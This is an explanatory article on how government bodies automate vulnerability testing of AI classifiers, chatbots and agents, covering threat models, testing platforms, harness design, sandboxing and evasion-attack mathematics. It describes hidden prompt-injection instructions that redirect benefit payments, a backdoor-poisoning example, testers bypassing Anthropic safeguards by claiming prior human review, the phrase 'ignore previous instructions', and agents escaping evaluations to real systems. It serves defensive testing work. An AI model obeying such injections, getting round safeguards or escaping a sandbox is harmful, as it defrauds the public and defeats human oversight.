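# How governments run automated vulnerability tests on the AI models they use

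## What is tested, and against whom

Automated vulnerability testing of AI models uses software to attack a model, or a system built around one, so that its owner can find weaknesses before a hostile person does. Security specialists call it red teaming when a tester plays the attacker, whether by hand or with software. Several government bodies, most visibly in the United States and Singapore, are building platforms to automate this. The platforms test classifiers, which sort images or other data into categories; language models, which generate text; and agents, which are language models that can operate other software. The aim is to attack a model before release and keep attacking it while it is in use.

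Suppose a state benefits office puts a chatbot on its website. The office rents a language model from a commercial supplier and gives it standing instructions, known as a system prompt, to answer questions about housing and food assistance and never discuss another person's case. The chatbot can search the office's rule book, read the payslips and letters that applicants upload, look up a case file, and change the bank account that receives a payment. A separate image classifier labels the uploaded documents as genuine or suspect.

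People can attack a government's AI model through what they type or upload, without stealing a password or breaking into a computer. One applicant types a long story in which the chatbot plays a sympathetic caseworker, and the chatbot tells him that he qualifies for a payment that the rules deny him. A fraudster uploads a payslip with an instruction in white text on the white page to treat the income as verified. No human notices the line, but the model reads it. A similar line might ask for a former spouse's case file or supply a new bank account number. Someone else alters a few pixels in a forged letter until the classifier passes it as genuine.

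The hidden line is a prompt injection, an instruction placed in a language model's input to override those of its operator. It is indirect because it sits in material the model reads, so the attacker doesn't have to address the chatbot. The doctored letter is an evasion attack, which makes a small change to an input so that a model misclassifies it.

### How an AI vulnerability differs from a software flaw

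An AI vulnerability is a weakness in a model, or in the system around it, that lets someone cause wrong, unsafe or unauthorised behaviour or extract protected information. Most of this definition could also describe an ordinary software flaw, but the two differ when someone tries to repair them.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a flaw that web developers have known about for nearly thirty years. In SQL injection, a website puts whatever a visitor types into a database query. An attacker types a database command, and the database runs it. A programmer can remove the cause by finding the code that builds the query and rewriting it as a parameterised query, so that the database treats anything typed as data.

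A language model has no such place to make a repair. It receives the operator's instructions and the applicant's payslip as one run of text, and it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all of it. Developers can train the model to favour the operator's instructions, mark the payslip as outside material, or scan for suspicious phrases. These measures lower the risk, but they impose a distinction between instructions and outside material that the underlying technology does not make. A filter that blocks "ignore previous instructions", for example, cannot catch the endless ways of rephrasing it. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix this vulnerability as completely as parameterised queries fixed the older one. He advises against using a language model where the owner cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

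Whether an attack works is often also a matter of chance. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same hidden line can fail on one attempt and work on the next. If it works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, a tester who tries it once will most likely pass the chatbot as safe, while a fraudster who tries it a hundred times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^100).

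A classifier may give the same answer to the same image every time, but its weakness is still statistical because it learned the boundary between genuine and suspect images from examples. An attacker looks for an image just across that boundary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines its field by attacks that exploit this "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning. Its examples include altered stop signs that a vision model mistakes for speed limit signs.

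Patches are hard to trust. Modern cryptographic algorithms often come with a formal proof that they are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the algorithms commonly used in AI have no equivalent, and developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. For instance, government testers found that they could get round safety mechanisms in Anthropic's models by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters in the text. Rozen and Godoy reported for Reuters in May 2026 that Anthropic said it had patched both weaknesses. Such patches presumably stop the tricks the testers tried and some close variants, but further tests would be needed to show whether they stop other rephrasings.

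This contrast is not absolute, because real weaknesses often combine a model that can be manipulated with carelessly written software around it. If the chatbot's look-up tool returns any case file whose number it receives, without checking who is asking, a programmer can fix that permanently with a few lines of code.

### Model, application and system

A tester therefore has to decide whether to test the model, the application or the wider system. The model is the trained network that the supplier rents out. The application is the model plus what the benefits office has added, such as the system prompt, the search over the rule book, and any guardrail (a filter that checks inputs or outputs and can block them). The wider system also includes the case database, the payment software, and the permissions that determine how much access the chatbot has to each.

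A change to the application can make a model behave badly even when the model itself is unchanged. In the summer of 2025 the Grok chatbot, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gave antisemitic and pro-Hitler replies after someone had apparently added an instruction to its system prompt telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, was studying Grok and its rivals at the time. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described the method in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. His team tests a model with no system prompt, then with a system prompt, then with a "negative" one, presumably written to draw out bad behaviour. Comparing the three runs gives some idea of how much of the behaviour comes from the model and how much from its instructions.

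The damage an attack can do depends largely on the model's permissions in the wider system. David C's rule of thumb is to imagine giving the attacker direct control of every tool the model can use. By that standard, an attacker could use a chatbot that only quotes the rule book to mislead people, and could also send their money elsewhere if the same model had access to payment details. According to Rozen and Godoy, OpenAI and government scientists probed weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. These weaknesses could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

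The scope of testing is wider still for military systems. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has asked industry for tools to assess the whole pipeline through which an AI-enabled system is developed and deployed. Its request lists malicious software between a sensor and the model it feeds, which could give the model false input even when the model works as designed.

### Threat models and levels of access

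No system is secure against every attacker, so a test result is meaningful only relative to a particular one. A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and change.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal, distinguishing attacks on availability, integrity and privacy, and adding misuse for generative models. Someone attacks availability by sending the benefits chatbot requests designed to use so much computing power that other applicants cannot get an answer. The false payslip is an attack on integrity, and the request for a former spouse's file is an attack on privacy. Misuse means getting round developers' restrictions on a model to obtain harmful output.

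What the attacker can change matters just as much. An applicant controls only his own messages and uploads. Someone who can slip material into the training data can carry out a different kind of attack, which Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning. In a backdoor poisoning attack, the attacker teaches the model to respond to a hidden pattern, then submits an input that contains it. If someone had poisoned the office's document classifier this way, forged letters with a certain mark in the corner might pass every time, and a tester who did not know about the mark could try thousands of other forgeries without discovering the problem.

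The remaining part of a threat model is knowledge:

- In white-box testing, the tester has the model's internal parameters. The fullest version in the NIST taxonomy assumes complete knowledge of the training data and the model's design too.
- In black-box testing, the tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs.
- Grey-box testing covers the range between, for instance a tester who knows the design of the model but not its parameters, or who has the parameters but not the training data.

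DARPA's request adds a "hidden box", presumably for an attacker who cannot even query the target.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have. White-box attacks rest on strong assumptions, and researchers run them mainly to learn how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary. The fraudster with the payslip is a black-box attacker. But if the office had built its chatbot on a model whose parameters anyone can download, a fraudster could practise on a private copy with white-box access, so the office would be unwise to plan only for black-box attackers.

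Governments cannot always choose how much access they get to a model. Whitman told FedScoop that GSA uses commercial language models through the large cloud companies, an arrangement that generally lets customers only send prompts and read replies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, had more access when it worked with Anthropic, which gave it unreleased models and detailed documentation of known vulnerabilities and safety mechanisms. This made its testing partly grey-box. Clean results from CAISI and from an agency with an ordinary customer account would therefore be evidence of different strength, even for the same model.

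### Four kinds of test

Officials and journalists use the words "testing" and "evaluation" for at least four activities.

Benchmarking measures how well a model performs when nobody is trying to make it fail. The benefits office might ask its chatbot 500 questions about eligibility and count the correct answers. In July, NIST (2026) opened a benchmarking programme that shows developers how their models compare with others on the same data and measures. The first tasks, listed on NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST keeps the data private so that models can't train on it before the test.

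In vulnerability testing, the tester acts as an adversary and attacks the model or the application around it. For example, the tester checks whether the chatbot that answered 490 of the 500 questions correctly will approve a false claim when a payslip contains an instruction to do so. A high benchmark score does not show whether it will. Only vulnerability testing looks for AI vulnerabilities in the sense defined above. GSA separates these steps on USAi, its platform for trying out commercial models. In FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*, one official described separate evaluations for safety, performance and red teaming.

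Penetration testing, which is authorised hacking into computer systems, long predates language models, but it can be confused with testing AI models when an AI tool carries it out. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) is developing such a tool to test some 2,000 government systems that hold citizens' data and transactions, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers*. A manual test can take a couple of months, and GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, wants to replace yearly tests with continuous ones. The agency has used automated tools since January 2026 and plans to extend AI-driven ones across the government. The targets are ordinary computer systems, some of which may have no AI in them.

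Capability testing examines whether a model could help an attacker harm somebody else. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had completed a framework for measuring whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks, as an executive order of 2 June required. Developers may decline to take part. A model's skill at hacking does not show whether it would fall for the hidden line in the payslip.

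The same institution may run several kinds of test. CAISI studies whether unreleased models could assist cyberattacks or the development of chemical and biological weapons, and it also looks for ways around the models' protections, as it did with Anthropic's. These two kinds of test overlap in practice, because a dangerous capability matters more if users can get around the model's refusals. CAISI has also been helping with models that the government itself uses since March 2026, when GSA announced that the centre would supply tools and guidance for USAi evaluations.

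### The main platforms

Four of the best-documented platforms concern AI that governments use themselves or may buy. The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) belongs to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Bennet's *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* (2022) describes the call to industry that began the programme, which was about object detection and image classification. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, a contractor's account, still centres on computer vision. CDAO lists JATIC on its *Testing and Evaluation* page, which indicates that the programme continues. MYSTIC DEPOT is so far a request for bids, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026) describes. An evaluation harness is software that connects to a target, tests it, and scores and reports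 the results. USAi is in use, and FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* explains that agencies now pay for it. Litmus tests generative AI applications in Singapore's public sector, though GovTech Singapore's *Litmus* page, last updated in May 2025, labels it a proof of concept.

The US Department of Energy builds testing tools mainly for others to use. Utilities, grid operators and their suppliers can upload their own models to Mjölnir, according to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). The department offers Stormbreaker, which tests language models and agents, to much the same users, according to its *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). Neither announcement reports that any model has been tested or any weakness found. Lantern is a research tool at Oak Ridge National Laboratory,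 and GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* mentions Photon as its future counterpart.

| Platform | Operator | Target, and whose it is | Date and status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JATIC | CDAO | Mainly computer-vision models; the Pentagon's own | Call to industry November 2022; tools available | Bennet; Kitware |
| MYSTIC DEPOT | Defense Innovation Unit and Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Any vendor's AI system offered for government use | Solicited 11 March 2026 | DefenseScoop |
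| USAi | GSA | Commercial language models for federal agencies | Launched August 2025; in use | FedScoop |
| Litmus | GovTech | Generative AI applications; Singapore's public sector | Proof of concept, May 2025 | GovTech Singapore |
| Mjölnir | Energy Department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | AI models for energy operations; utilities' and vendors' own | Launch announced 14 April 2026 | Department of Energy |
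| Stormbreaker | Energy Department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Language models and agents in power systems; offered to utilities and others | Release announced 16 July 2026 | Department of Energy |
| Lantern | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | AI models under adversarial attack; for the laboratory's research | In use by researchers | GovCIO Media & Research |

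## How a testing platform is built

An automated testing platform repeats a human tester's work thousands of times. MYSTIC DEPOT, a March 2026 request for an evaluation harness from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, is one of the fullest public descriptions of what a government wants from such a platform. According to DefenseScoop, the request lists five parts. The table shows what each part generally does in a harness.

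| Part | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model interface | A probe in the harness's own format | Software translates the probe into a form the target accepts, sends it and collects the answer | A reply in the same format for every target |
| Execution engine | A list of probes and a plan for running them | The engine prepares the test environment, runs each probe as often as the plan requires and resets everything between attempts | A transcript of each attempt |
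| Measurement and scoring | Transcripts and a definition of success | A judge decides whether each attack worked | A verdict on each attempt, and totals |
| Output and reporting | Verdicts and transcripts | Software groups the results by weakness and severity | A summary for officials and detailed records for engineers |
| Continuous monitoring and analytics | A new model, or a change to the application | The platform repeats its tests and compares the results with earlier ones | An updated record, or a warning |

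Each part can fail in a way that gives the tester a false result. A model interface can connect to the wrong system. If the benefits office's harness sends its probes straight to the supplier's model, it bypasses the system prompt, the guardrail and the payment tool, so the results describe a different product from the one applicants will use. The interface can also hide errors. If the supplier's server is busy and returns an empty reply, a judge that checks for signs of a successful attack will find none and will record that the chatbot resisted the attempt.

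The execution engine has to start every attempt from the same state. If one attack changes a fictional applicant's bank account and the engine doesn't change it back, the platform may attribute that change to the next attack. MYSTIC DEPOT makes the engine harder to build because it asks for a simulation of "operational stress and network degradation" to show how a model performs on a poor connection. The simulation has to be reproducible so that testers can tell a weak model from one that had a worse connection.

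Scoring is unreliable when the harm lies in the chatbot's actions and the judge reads only its replies. A chatbot may say it has changed an account number when it hasn't, or change the number and then reply only about eligibility. The judge needs to check the payment records as well as the transcript. If the judge is a language model, instructions in the transcript may also mislead it.

A report's summary can obscure the most important result. If 20 out of 1,000 attacks succeed and all 20 redirect a payment, the summary might give only a failure rate of 2%, which sounds tolerable. Peck, a Defense News correspondent, quotes DIU's requirement that results be "easily understood and can be acted upon by decision makers". To meet it, a report would have to identify the weakness behind each failure and give engineers a way to reach the transcripts.

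Continuous monitoring depends on comparing results over time, and the comparison is less reliable when other parts of the test change. If the office replaces its judge in the same week that the supplier releases a new model, a fall in successful attacks could come from either change. In MYSTIC DEPOT, the monitoring component also "automates model ingestion and evaluation", so a newly released model would enter the test queue without manual setup.

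### What MYSTIC DEPOT has asked for, and what exists

Besides red teaming, the request covers evaluations of agents and evaluations with a human in the loop, according to ExecutiveGov. DIU also wants to know whether people and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Vendors must supply a method for breaking a mission into measurable tasks and writing benchmarks that distinguish good models from mediocre ones and that developers can't easily game.

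Under the brief published wording on attacks, the harness should support "automated red-teaming, including the execution of adversarial prompts and attack patterns". A product could arguably satisfy this by replaying a fixed list of known attacks or by inventing new ones in response to the target's replies. The second would be a much more demanding test, so we can infer little from the wording alone about how demanding the finished platform's tests would be.

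It is also unclear whether anyone is building the platform. Vendors had from 11 to 24 March to respond. Under its general terms for buying technology, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) publishes a problem statement that is broader than a traditional solicitation, and companies answer with a short brief, then a pitch, then a full proposal. DIU can then sign an agreement for a prototype. No report of an award seems to have appeared by early October 2026, though DIU could have signed an agreement without any report of it.

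The Pentagon had already been looking for something similar. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) describes earlier work for the Department of Defense by a team that included Virginia Tech researchers. Slides in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) noted "widespread interest" in testing infrastructure for the whole department. JATIC and a British framework called Inspect are more useful sources for working designs.

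### JATIC's interchangeable libraries

According to Kitware, JATIC began because defence programmes were each writing their own testing tools, with little assurance that one team's software would work with another's. JATIC addresses this with separate software libraries that share a standard for connecting to one another. The programme is funded from fiscal year 2023 to 2029, according to OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation*.

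The standard is called MAITE, for Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* explains the need for it with the example of a tester who wants to use model X with dataset Y, after alteration Z, and measure the result with metrics A, B and C. This is usually possible, but only after somebody has written code to translate between them. A department with ten models and six testing tools may need up to 60 such translations. With a common standard, it needs at most 16, one for each model and each tool.

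MAITE defines five kinds of component:

- A dataset holds individual examples. Each consists of an input (such as an image), the correct answer, and metadata, which is information about the example.
- A dataloader delivers those examples in batches.
- An augmentation takes a batch, alters it and passes it on.
- A model takes a batch of inputs and returns predictions.
- A metric compares the predictions with the correct answers.

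MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Overview of MAITE Protocols* (2025) specifies the format of the data that components exchange. In a problem with four classes, numbered from 0 to 3, the correct answer "class 2" is the list [0, 0, 1, 0]. A model's prediction might be [0.1, 0.0, 0.7, 0.2], which puts most of the weight on the correct class. Models that locate objects return the four coordinates of a box around each object, a label for the box, and a score. The standard also lets components written with different numerical software exchange these lists.

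Suppose the benefits office wants to test its document classifier under JATIC. It writes a thin layer of code so that the classifier accepts and returns data in MAITE's form, and does the same for a collection of genuine and forged letters. It can then use the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which imitates flaws found in real images. NRTK's *MAITE Interoperability* describes wrappers that turn the toolkit's image changes into MAITE augmentations. The tester runs the classifier on the original letters and on the altered ones, then compares the two scores.

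JATIC has a separate library, HEART, for testing models against attacks rather than poor image quality. HEART offers a selection of methods from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source collection, and sorts them by whether an attacker could carry them out physically, what sort of change they make, and whether they need white-box or black-box access. HEART follows the MAITE standard, so an office that had prepared its classifier for NRTK would have done much of the work needed to attack it. The standard requires only that the model accept images and return predictions, which is enough for a black-box attack. For a white-box attack, the tester must also supply the model's internals.

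A type checker, software that examines code before it runs, can catch many mistakes early by confirming that a component has the required methods and handles the required types of data. It can't confirm that the numbers mean what they should. A detector that returned the corners of its boxes in the wrong order would still return a list of four numbers, and could pass the check. The tester might then blame the model for very low scores caused by the translation code. It is therefore worth running a few examples with known answers before trusting a new connection.

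JATIC includes tools for more than running attacks. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* lists software that looks for duplicates and biases in a dataset, and a tool that compares the data a model sees in operation with the data it learned from. A difference between the two can be an early sign that old test results no longer apply. Another library shows which parts of an image most influenced a prediction. Checkmaite gives people who may not know the individual libraries a single interface to the tools, and stores the results in a database where analysts can compare runs.

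These pieces cover most of the five parts in the MYSTIC DEPOT request. However, Checkmaite is built for computer vision, so it would help the benefits office test its document classifier but not its chatbot.

### Inspect's tasks

Inspect is an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute for testing language models. A test in Inspect, called a task, combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the inputs, each usually paired with an expected answer or guidance for grading. The solver is the procedure that gets a result from the model for each input. The scorer grades the result.

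The solver has no close equivalent in MAITE. A classifier takes an image and returns a prediction, which ends the test of that image. An agent may read a document, look up a file, receive the contents, and only then do something harmful. The solver manages this exchange. The simplest solver sends one question and collects one answer. A more complex one can add a system prompt, continue for several turns, or give the model tools and let it work until it finishes or reaches a limit.

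For the benefits chatbot, the dataset might contain 40 payslips, each with a different hidden line. The solver would upload each payslip, ask whether the applicant qualifies, and carry out any request the chatbot makes to use a tool. The scorer would check whether the bank account had changed. To test a second model, the office would change only the model's name, if both models can use the same tools.

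JATIC and Inspect put the attack in different places. In JATIC, the attack is typically a change to an existing example, so the tester can compare results before and after the change. In Inspect, the tester can write the attack into the dataset in advance or put it in the solver, where it can respond to the target's replies. Putting it in the solver allows stronger attacks but makes the test harder to repeat, because two runs may contain different conversations.

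A government that uses both classifiers and language models would probably need both kinds of design. It could still use one system for requests, reports and stored records, with a separate testing engine for each type of model. Neither framework includes rules for when a test is due or who must read the result, so the office has to build that part itself.

### One test, from request to record

Suppose the supplier offers the benefits office a new version of its language model, and the office wants to know whether instructions hidden in payslips can redirect a payment.

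The tester's request first identifies the target, which is a test copy of the whole chatbot with the new model inside. It then states the threat model, which is an applicant who can upload documents and see replies but cannot see or change the system prompt. It also defines a successful attack as one that changes the account number in the payment records to the attacker's.

The execution engine creates a fictional applicant whose account number ends in 11. It uploads a payslip through the model interface, with an instruction in white text to send payments to an account ending in 99, then sends an ordinary question about eligibility. The chatbot reads the payslip and asks to use its payment tool. The engine passes that request to a simulated payment system, which changes the account and reports success. The chatbot tells the applicant that she seems to qualify for help with her rent, but doesn't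 mention the account.

The scorer finds the number ending in 99 and marks the attempt as a successful attack. The engine then deletes the applicant, recreates her and tries again. If the attack works on 3 out of 50 attempts, the report records a finding, with the three transcripts attached.

Six months later, an engineer who has changed the chatbot wants to repeat the test. The stored record must contain enough for her to do so without asking the original tester:

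- **Model version.** The supplier's exact identifier and the date of the test. A general product name is too vague, because the supplier may put a new model behind the same name. If the office holds the model's files, it can store a digital fingerprint that changes whenever a file does.
- **System prompt and application.** The full text of the prompt, the guardrail's version, and a description of each tool and what it may do.
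- **Settings.** The degree of randomness, the limit on the length of replies, the number of attempts, and the rule for retrying after an error.
- **Probe version.** The uploaded file itself. A description such as "payslip with hidden text" won't do, since a program that converts the file to another format may remove the hidden line.
- **Judge version.** The scoring code or, if the judge is a language model, its identifier, instructions and settings.
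- **Starting conditions.** The contents of the fictional records, and the version of the harness.
- **What happened.** Every message, tool request, error and verdict, including those from attempts that failed.

MAITE has some of this built in. Models, datasets and augmentations must each carry an identifier, and an augmentation can record the exact change it made, such as how far it rotated an image. However, MAITE's minimum requirements are loose. In one of MIT Lincoln Laboratory's examples, a model's identifier is the name of the code that defines it. If a team retrained that model without renaming the code, both versions would have the same identifier. A government platform would need its own, stricter rule.

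Even with a perfect record, the engineer cannot reproduce the original replies word for word, because language models generate text with some randomness. She can only check whether the attack still succeeds at about the same rate. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, she cannot repeat the test at all. She can still give the old transcripts to a new judge, which is an easy way to find out whether a change in the results comes from the judge or the chatbot.

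Keeping these records takes work. A draft NIST guide on documenting datasets and models lists trade-offs between making documentation informative, keeping it current and keeping the work manageable. Automation helps, because a test harness can save its settings every time it runs. The records also need protection, because anyone who obtains them can use them to repeat the attacks.

### What government use adds

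MYSTIC DEPOT's harness must run on unclassified systems, in classified clouds and in air-gapped environments, which have no connection to outside networks. In practice, each environment needs its own copy. An air-gapped copy can't send transcripts to a commercial judge over the internet, so it needs a judge that runs inside the environment. It also can't download the latest probes, so someone has to approve them and carry them in. Until then, the copies run different sets of probes.

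Test results may be hard to share between networks. If testers on a classified network discover that a certain wording defeats a model, the finding may be classified, and the team that runs the same model on a public website may never hear of it. Officials also can't assume that a pass on one network applies to another, because the model on the classified network may be an older version with different tools and a different system prompt. A platform should therefore record which installation produced each result and repeat at least some tests on every installation.

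Vendor neutrality is the second addition. DIU wants a harness that gives "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors" (quoted in Peck). A common model interface is necessary for this but doesn't ensure it. If testers develop attacks on company A's model, keep only those that work, and then run them on models from A and B, A's model will probably look worse. A judge made by one of the competing companies might also favour that company's style of answer. Testers can reduce the first bias by developing attacks on several models, and the second by having people check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

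A testing platform needs to be vendor-neutral for practical reasons as well as for fairness, because the models a government can use may change. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports agreements that open classified military environments to eight companies. It also reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, which effectively cut off models that had been among the few available in those environments. A test harness that used one of those models as its judge would have needed a new judge, and its old and new scores would not have been comparable until the new judge had re-scored the stored transcripts.

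The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Defense Department should replace vendor-led or improvised evaluation with testing that it leads itself, including tests after it has bought a system. I think the case for this is strong where the vendor would otherwise choose the attacks on its own product. The department would still depend on the vendor for access, however.

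For most commercial models that access is black-box, so the harness can't use the strongest white-box attacks. Open models are an exception. According to the TechSpot report, users can inspect and modify Nvidia's Nemotron models, which are part of the Pentagon agreements. If testers use white-box attacks on an open model and black-box attacks on its closed rivals, the open model may look weaker only because the attacks on it were stronger. It would be fairer to compare all the models on the same black-box tests and report the open model's white-box results separately.

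### Keeping the attack inside the test

In 2026, agents under evaluation at or for several AI companies reached real outside systems. Anthropic disclosed cases in July, and the UK AI Security Institute reported on the problem in August. A government office that tests agents must also prevent this, often with less experience of how agents behave. DIU's request covers this in general terms by requiring a harness that lets officials audit agents safely.

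A language model can't open a network connection by itself. It produces text that specifies an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and other software carries it out. During a test that software is usually the harness, so the people who build the harness decide what each action can access. This suggests dividing the platform into two parts. One part connects to the model and holds the credentials for using it. The other is a sealed workspace, often called a sandbox, where the agent's commands run. The sandbox doesn't need internet access, even if the model runs in a supplier's cloud.

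Some suppliers offer tools, such as web search, that run on their own servers. If the agent uses one, the action takes place outside the sandbox, and the harness may detect it only afterwards. The tester therefore has to switch such tools off or replace them with imitations.

Everything inside the sandbox should be fictional or a copy. The payment system is an imitation, the applicants are invented, and the passwords work nowhere else. An address based on a made-up company name may belong to a real company. Internet standards reserve certain addresses for examples and tests, and using these makes it less likely that a mistake in the network settings will direct an agent to a real server. If the agent needs extra software, the office can put approved copies inside the sandbox so that it doesn't need to download them from outside.

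Telling the agent to stay within the test is worthwhile, but a red-team test tries to make the agent disobey its operator, so the barrier has to work even when the agent disobeys. A diagram that shows the network as closed doesn't prove that it is, so before each run a small program inside the sandbox can try to connect to an outside network, and the engine can cancel the run if the program succeeds.

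Some escapes will happen anyway, so the platform needs a way to detect and stop them. The log of network traffic and tool requests should sit outside the sandbox, where the agent can't alter it. Limits on time, spending and the number of agents running at once reduce the damage a run can do before anyone checks it. Someone on duty needs the authority to halt a run without asking permission, and a list of whom to call if the agent has touched another organisation's systems. If a contractor runs the test, the contract should specify which side checks the isolation, because otherwise each may assume the other has done it.

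These measures make tests less realistic. An agent that finds an empty internet and a payment system with only three customers may behave differently than it would in a real office. Testers can spend more to make the imitation more realistic, but I would accept a less realistic test before giving an agent under attack access to live systems. A document classifier that only returns a label needs few of these precautions, while an agent that can run commands needs nearly all of them.

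An air gap protects the public internet from the agent, but it doesn't protect other computers on the same classified network. Those computers may hold more sensitive material than anything the agent could have reached outside, so the agent's sandbox has to be separate from that network too.

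## Attack tests on classifiers and sensor models

Attacks on a classifier are easier to automate than attacks on a chatbot. A classifier returns a label or a number, the tester knows the right answer for each example, and a program can calculate which small change to the input would cause the largest error. The same is largely true of a model that finds vehicles in drone footage or forecasts electricity demand for the next day.

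JATIC's HEART library takes its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). According to DARPA (2021), ART covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference. Extraction means copying a model by querying it, and inference means using the model's answers to learn about its training data. NIST's taxonomy covers all four but groups extraction and inference as attacks on privacy.

### Evasion

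Suppose x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a scanned letter, and y is the correct label. Developers train a classifier by reducing its loss, L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes the loss as large as possible without changing any input feature by more than a limit, ε (epsilon):

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

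The limit is a rough proxy for whether a person would notice the change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.03 lets the attacker make each pixel brighter or darker by up to 3% of the range.

A tester with white-box access can use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each feature increases. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. It moves every feature by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

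x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Take a classifier with three features and weights of 2, −1 and 0.5. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and a constant, and labels a letter suspect if the score is above zero. A forged letter scores 0.3. With ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers the first feature by 0.1, raises the second by 0.1 and lowers the third by 0.1. The score changes by

−0.2 − 0.1 − 0.05 = −0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = −0.35

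so it falls to −0.05, and the classifier passes the forgery as genuine. The smallest ε that reaches the boundary is 0.3 / 3.5, or about 0.086.

Random damage would probably not have done this. If a smudge moved each feature up or down by 0.1 at random, only one of the eight possible combinations would flip the decision. The difference is much greater for a large input. If a scan has 40,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every pixel by 0.001 in the worst direction moves the score by 0.4, while random changes of the same size typically move it by about 0.002. A classifier can therefore do well on tests with blurred or badly lit images, like those JATIC's NRTK runs, and still fail against an attacker.

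For a linear model, the one-step method finds the worst possible change. In a neural network the gradient itself changes as the input moves, so a direction that was right at the start may be wrong halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the iterated form, takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The clip operation keeps each feature within ε of its original value. Testers often run PGD from several random starting points because a single run can get stuck in a local optimum.

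To measure robustness, the tester attacks every example in a test set and counts how many the model still labels correctly. Repeating this at several values of ε gives a curve of that count against ε. Suppose the tester runs the linear classifier on ten letters, and it gets one wrong without any attack. The other nine scores are on the correct side of zero by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. An attack can move a score by at most 3.5 × ε.

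| ε | Largest change in score | Letters still correct | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 0.175 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0 of 10 | 0% |

Many researchers report the attack success rate instead. Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025), in *Lantern*, describe it as the percentage of altered images that the model misclassifies. In this example, it is 4 out of 10, or 40%, at ε = 0.1. But the classifier got one of those four letters wrong before the attack. A tester who excludes that letter, to count only the decisions that the attack changed, would report 3 out of 9, or 33%.

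For a neural network, the curve shows only the results of the attack used, and a better attack may lower it. High accuracy against the one-step method alone is weak evidence of robustness.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has published measurements from its research on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small images of things such as horses and dogs. Researchers usually let attacks on this collection change each pixel by up to 8/255 (ε), about 3% of the brightness range. The best earlier models were only about 70% accurate under attack. In a paper for a 2024 conference, the laboratory's Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74%. They used adversarial training, in which developers alter training images with attacks and teach the model to label the altered versions correctly. Models smaller than those in earlier research did well if trained on enough high-quality synthetic images.

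Bartoldson's team also estimated that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, however much computing power developers used. After showing attacked images to people, the researchers estimated that the original label no longer fitted about 10% of the images. An attack that makes a horse look like a dog to a human has arguably changed the right answer, so it makes little sense to count "dog" as an error by the model. This is also a reason to look at the altered images before choosing ε for a test.

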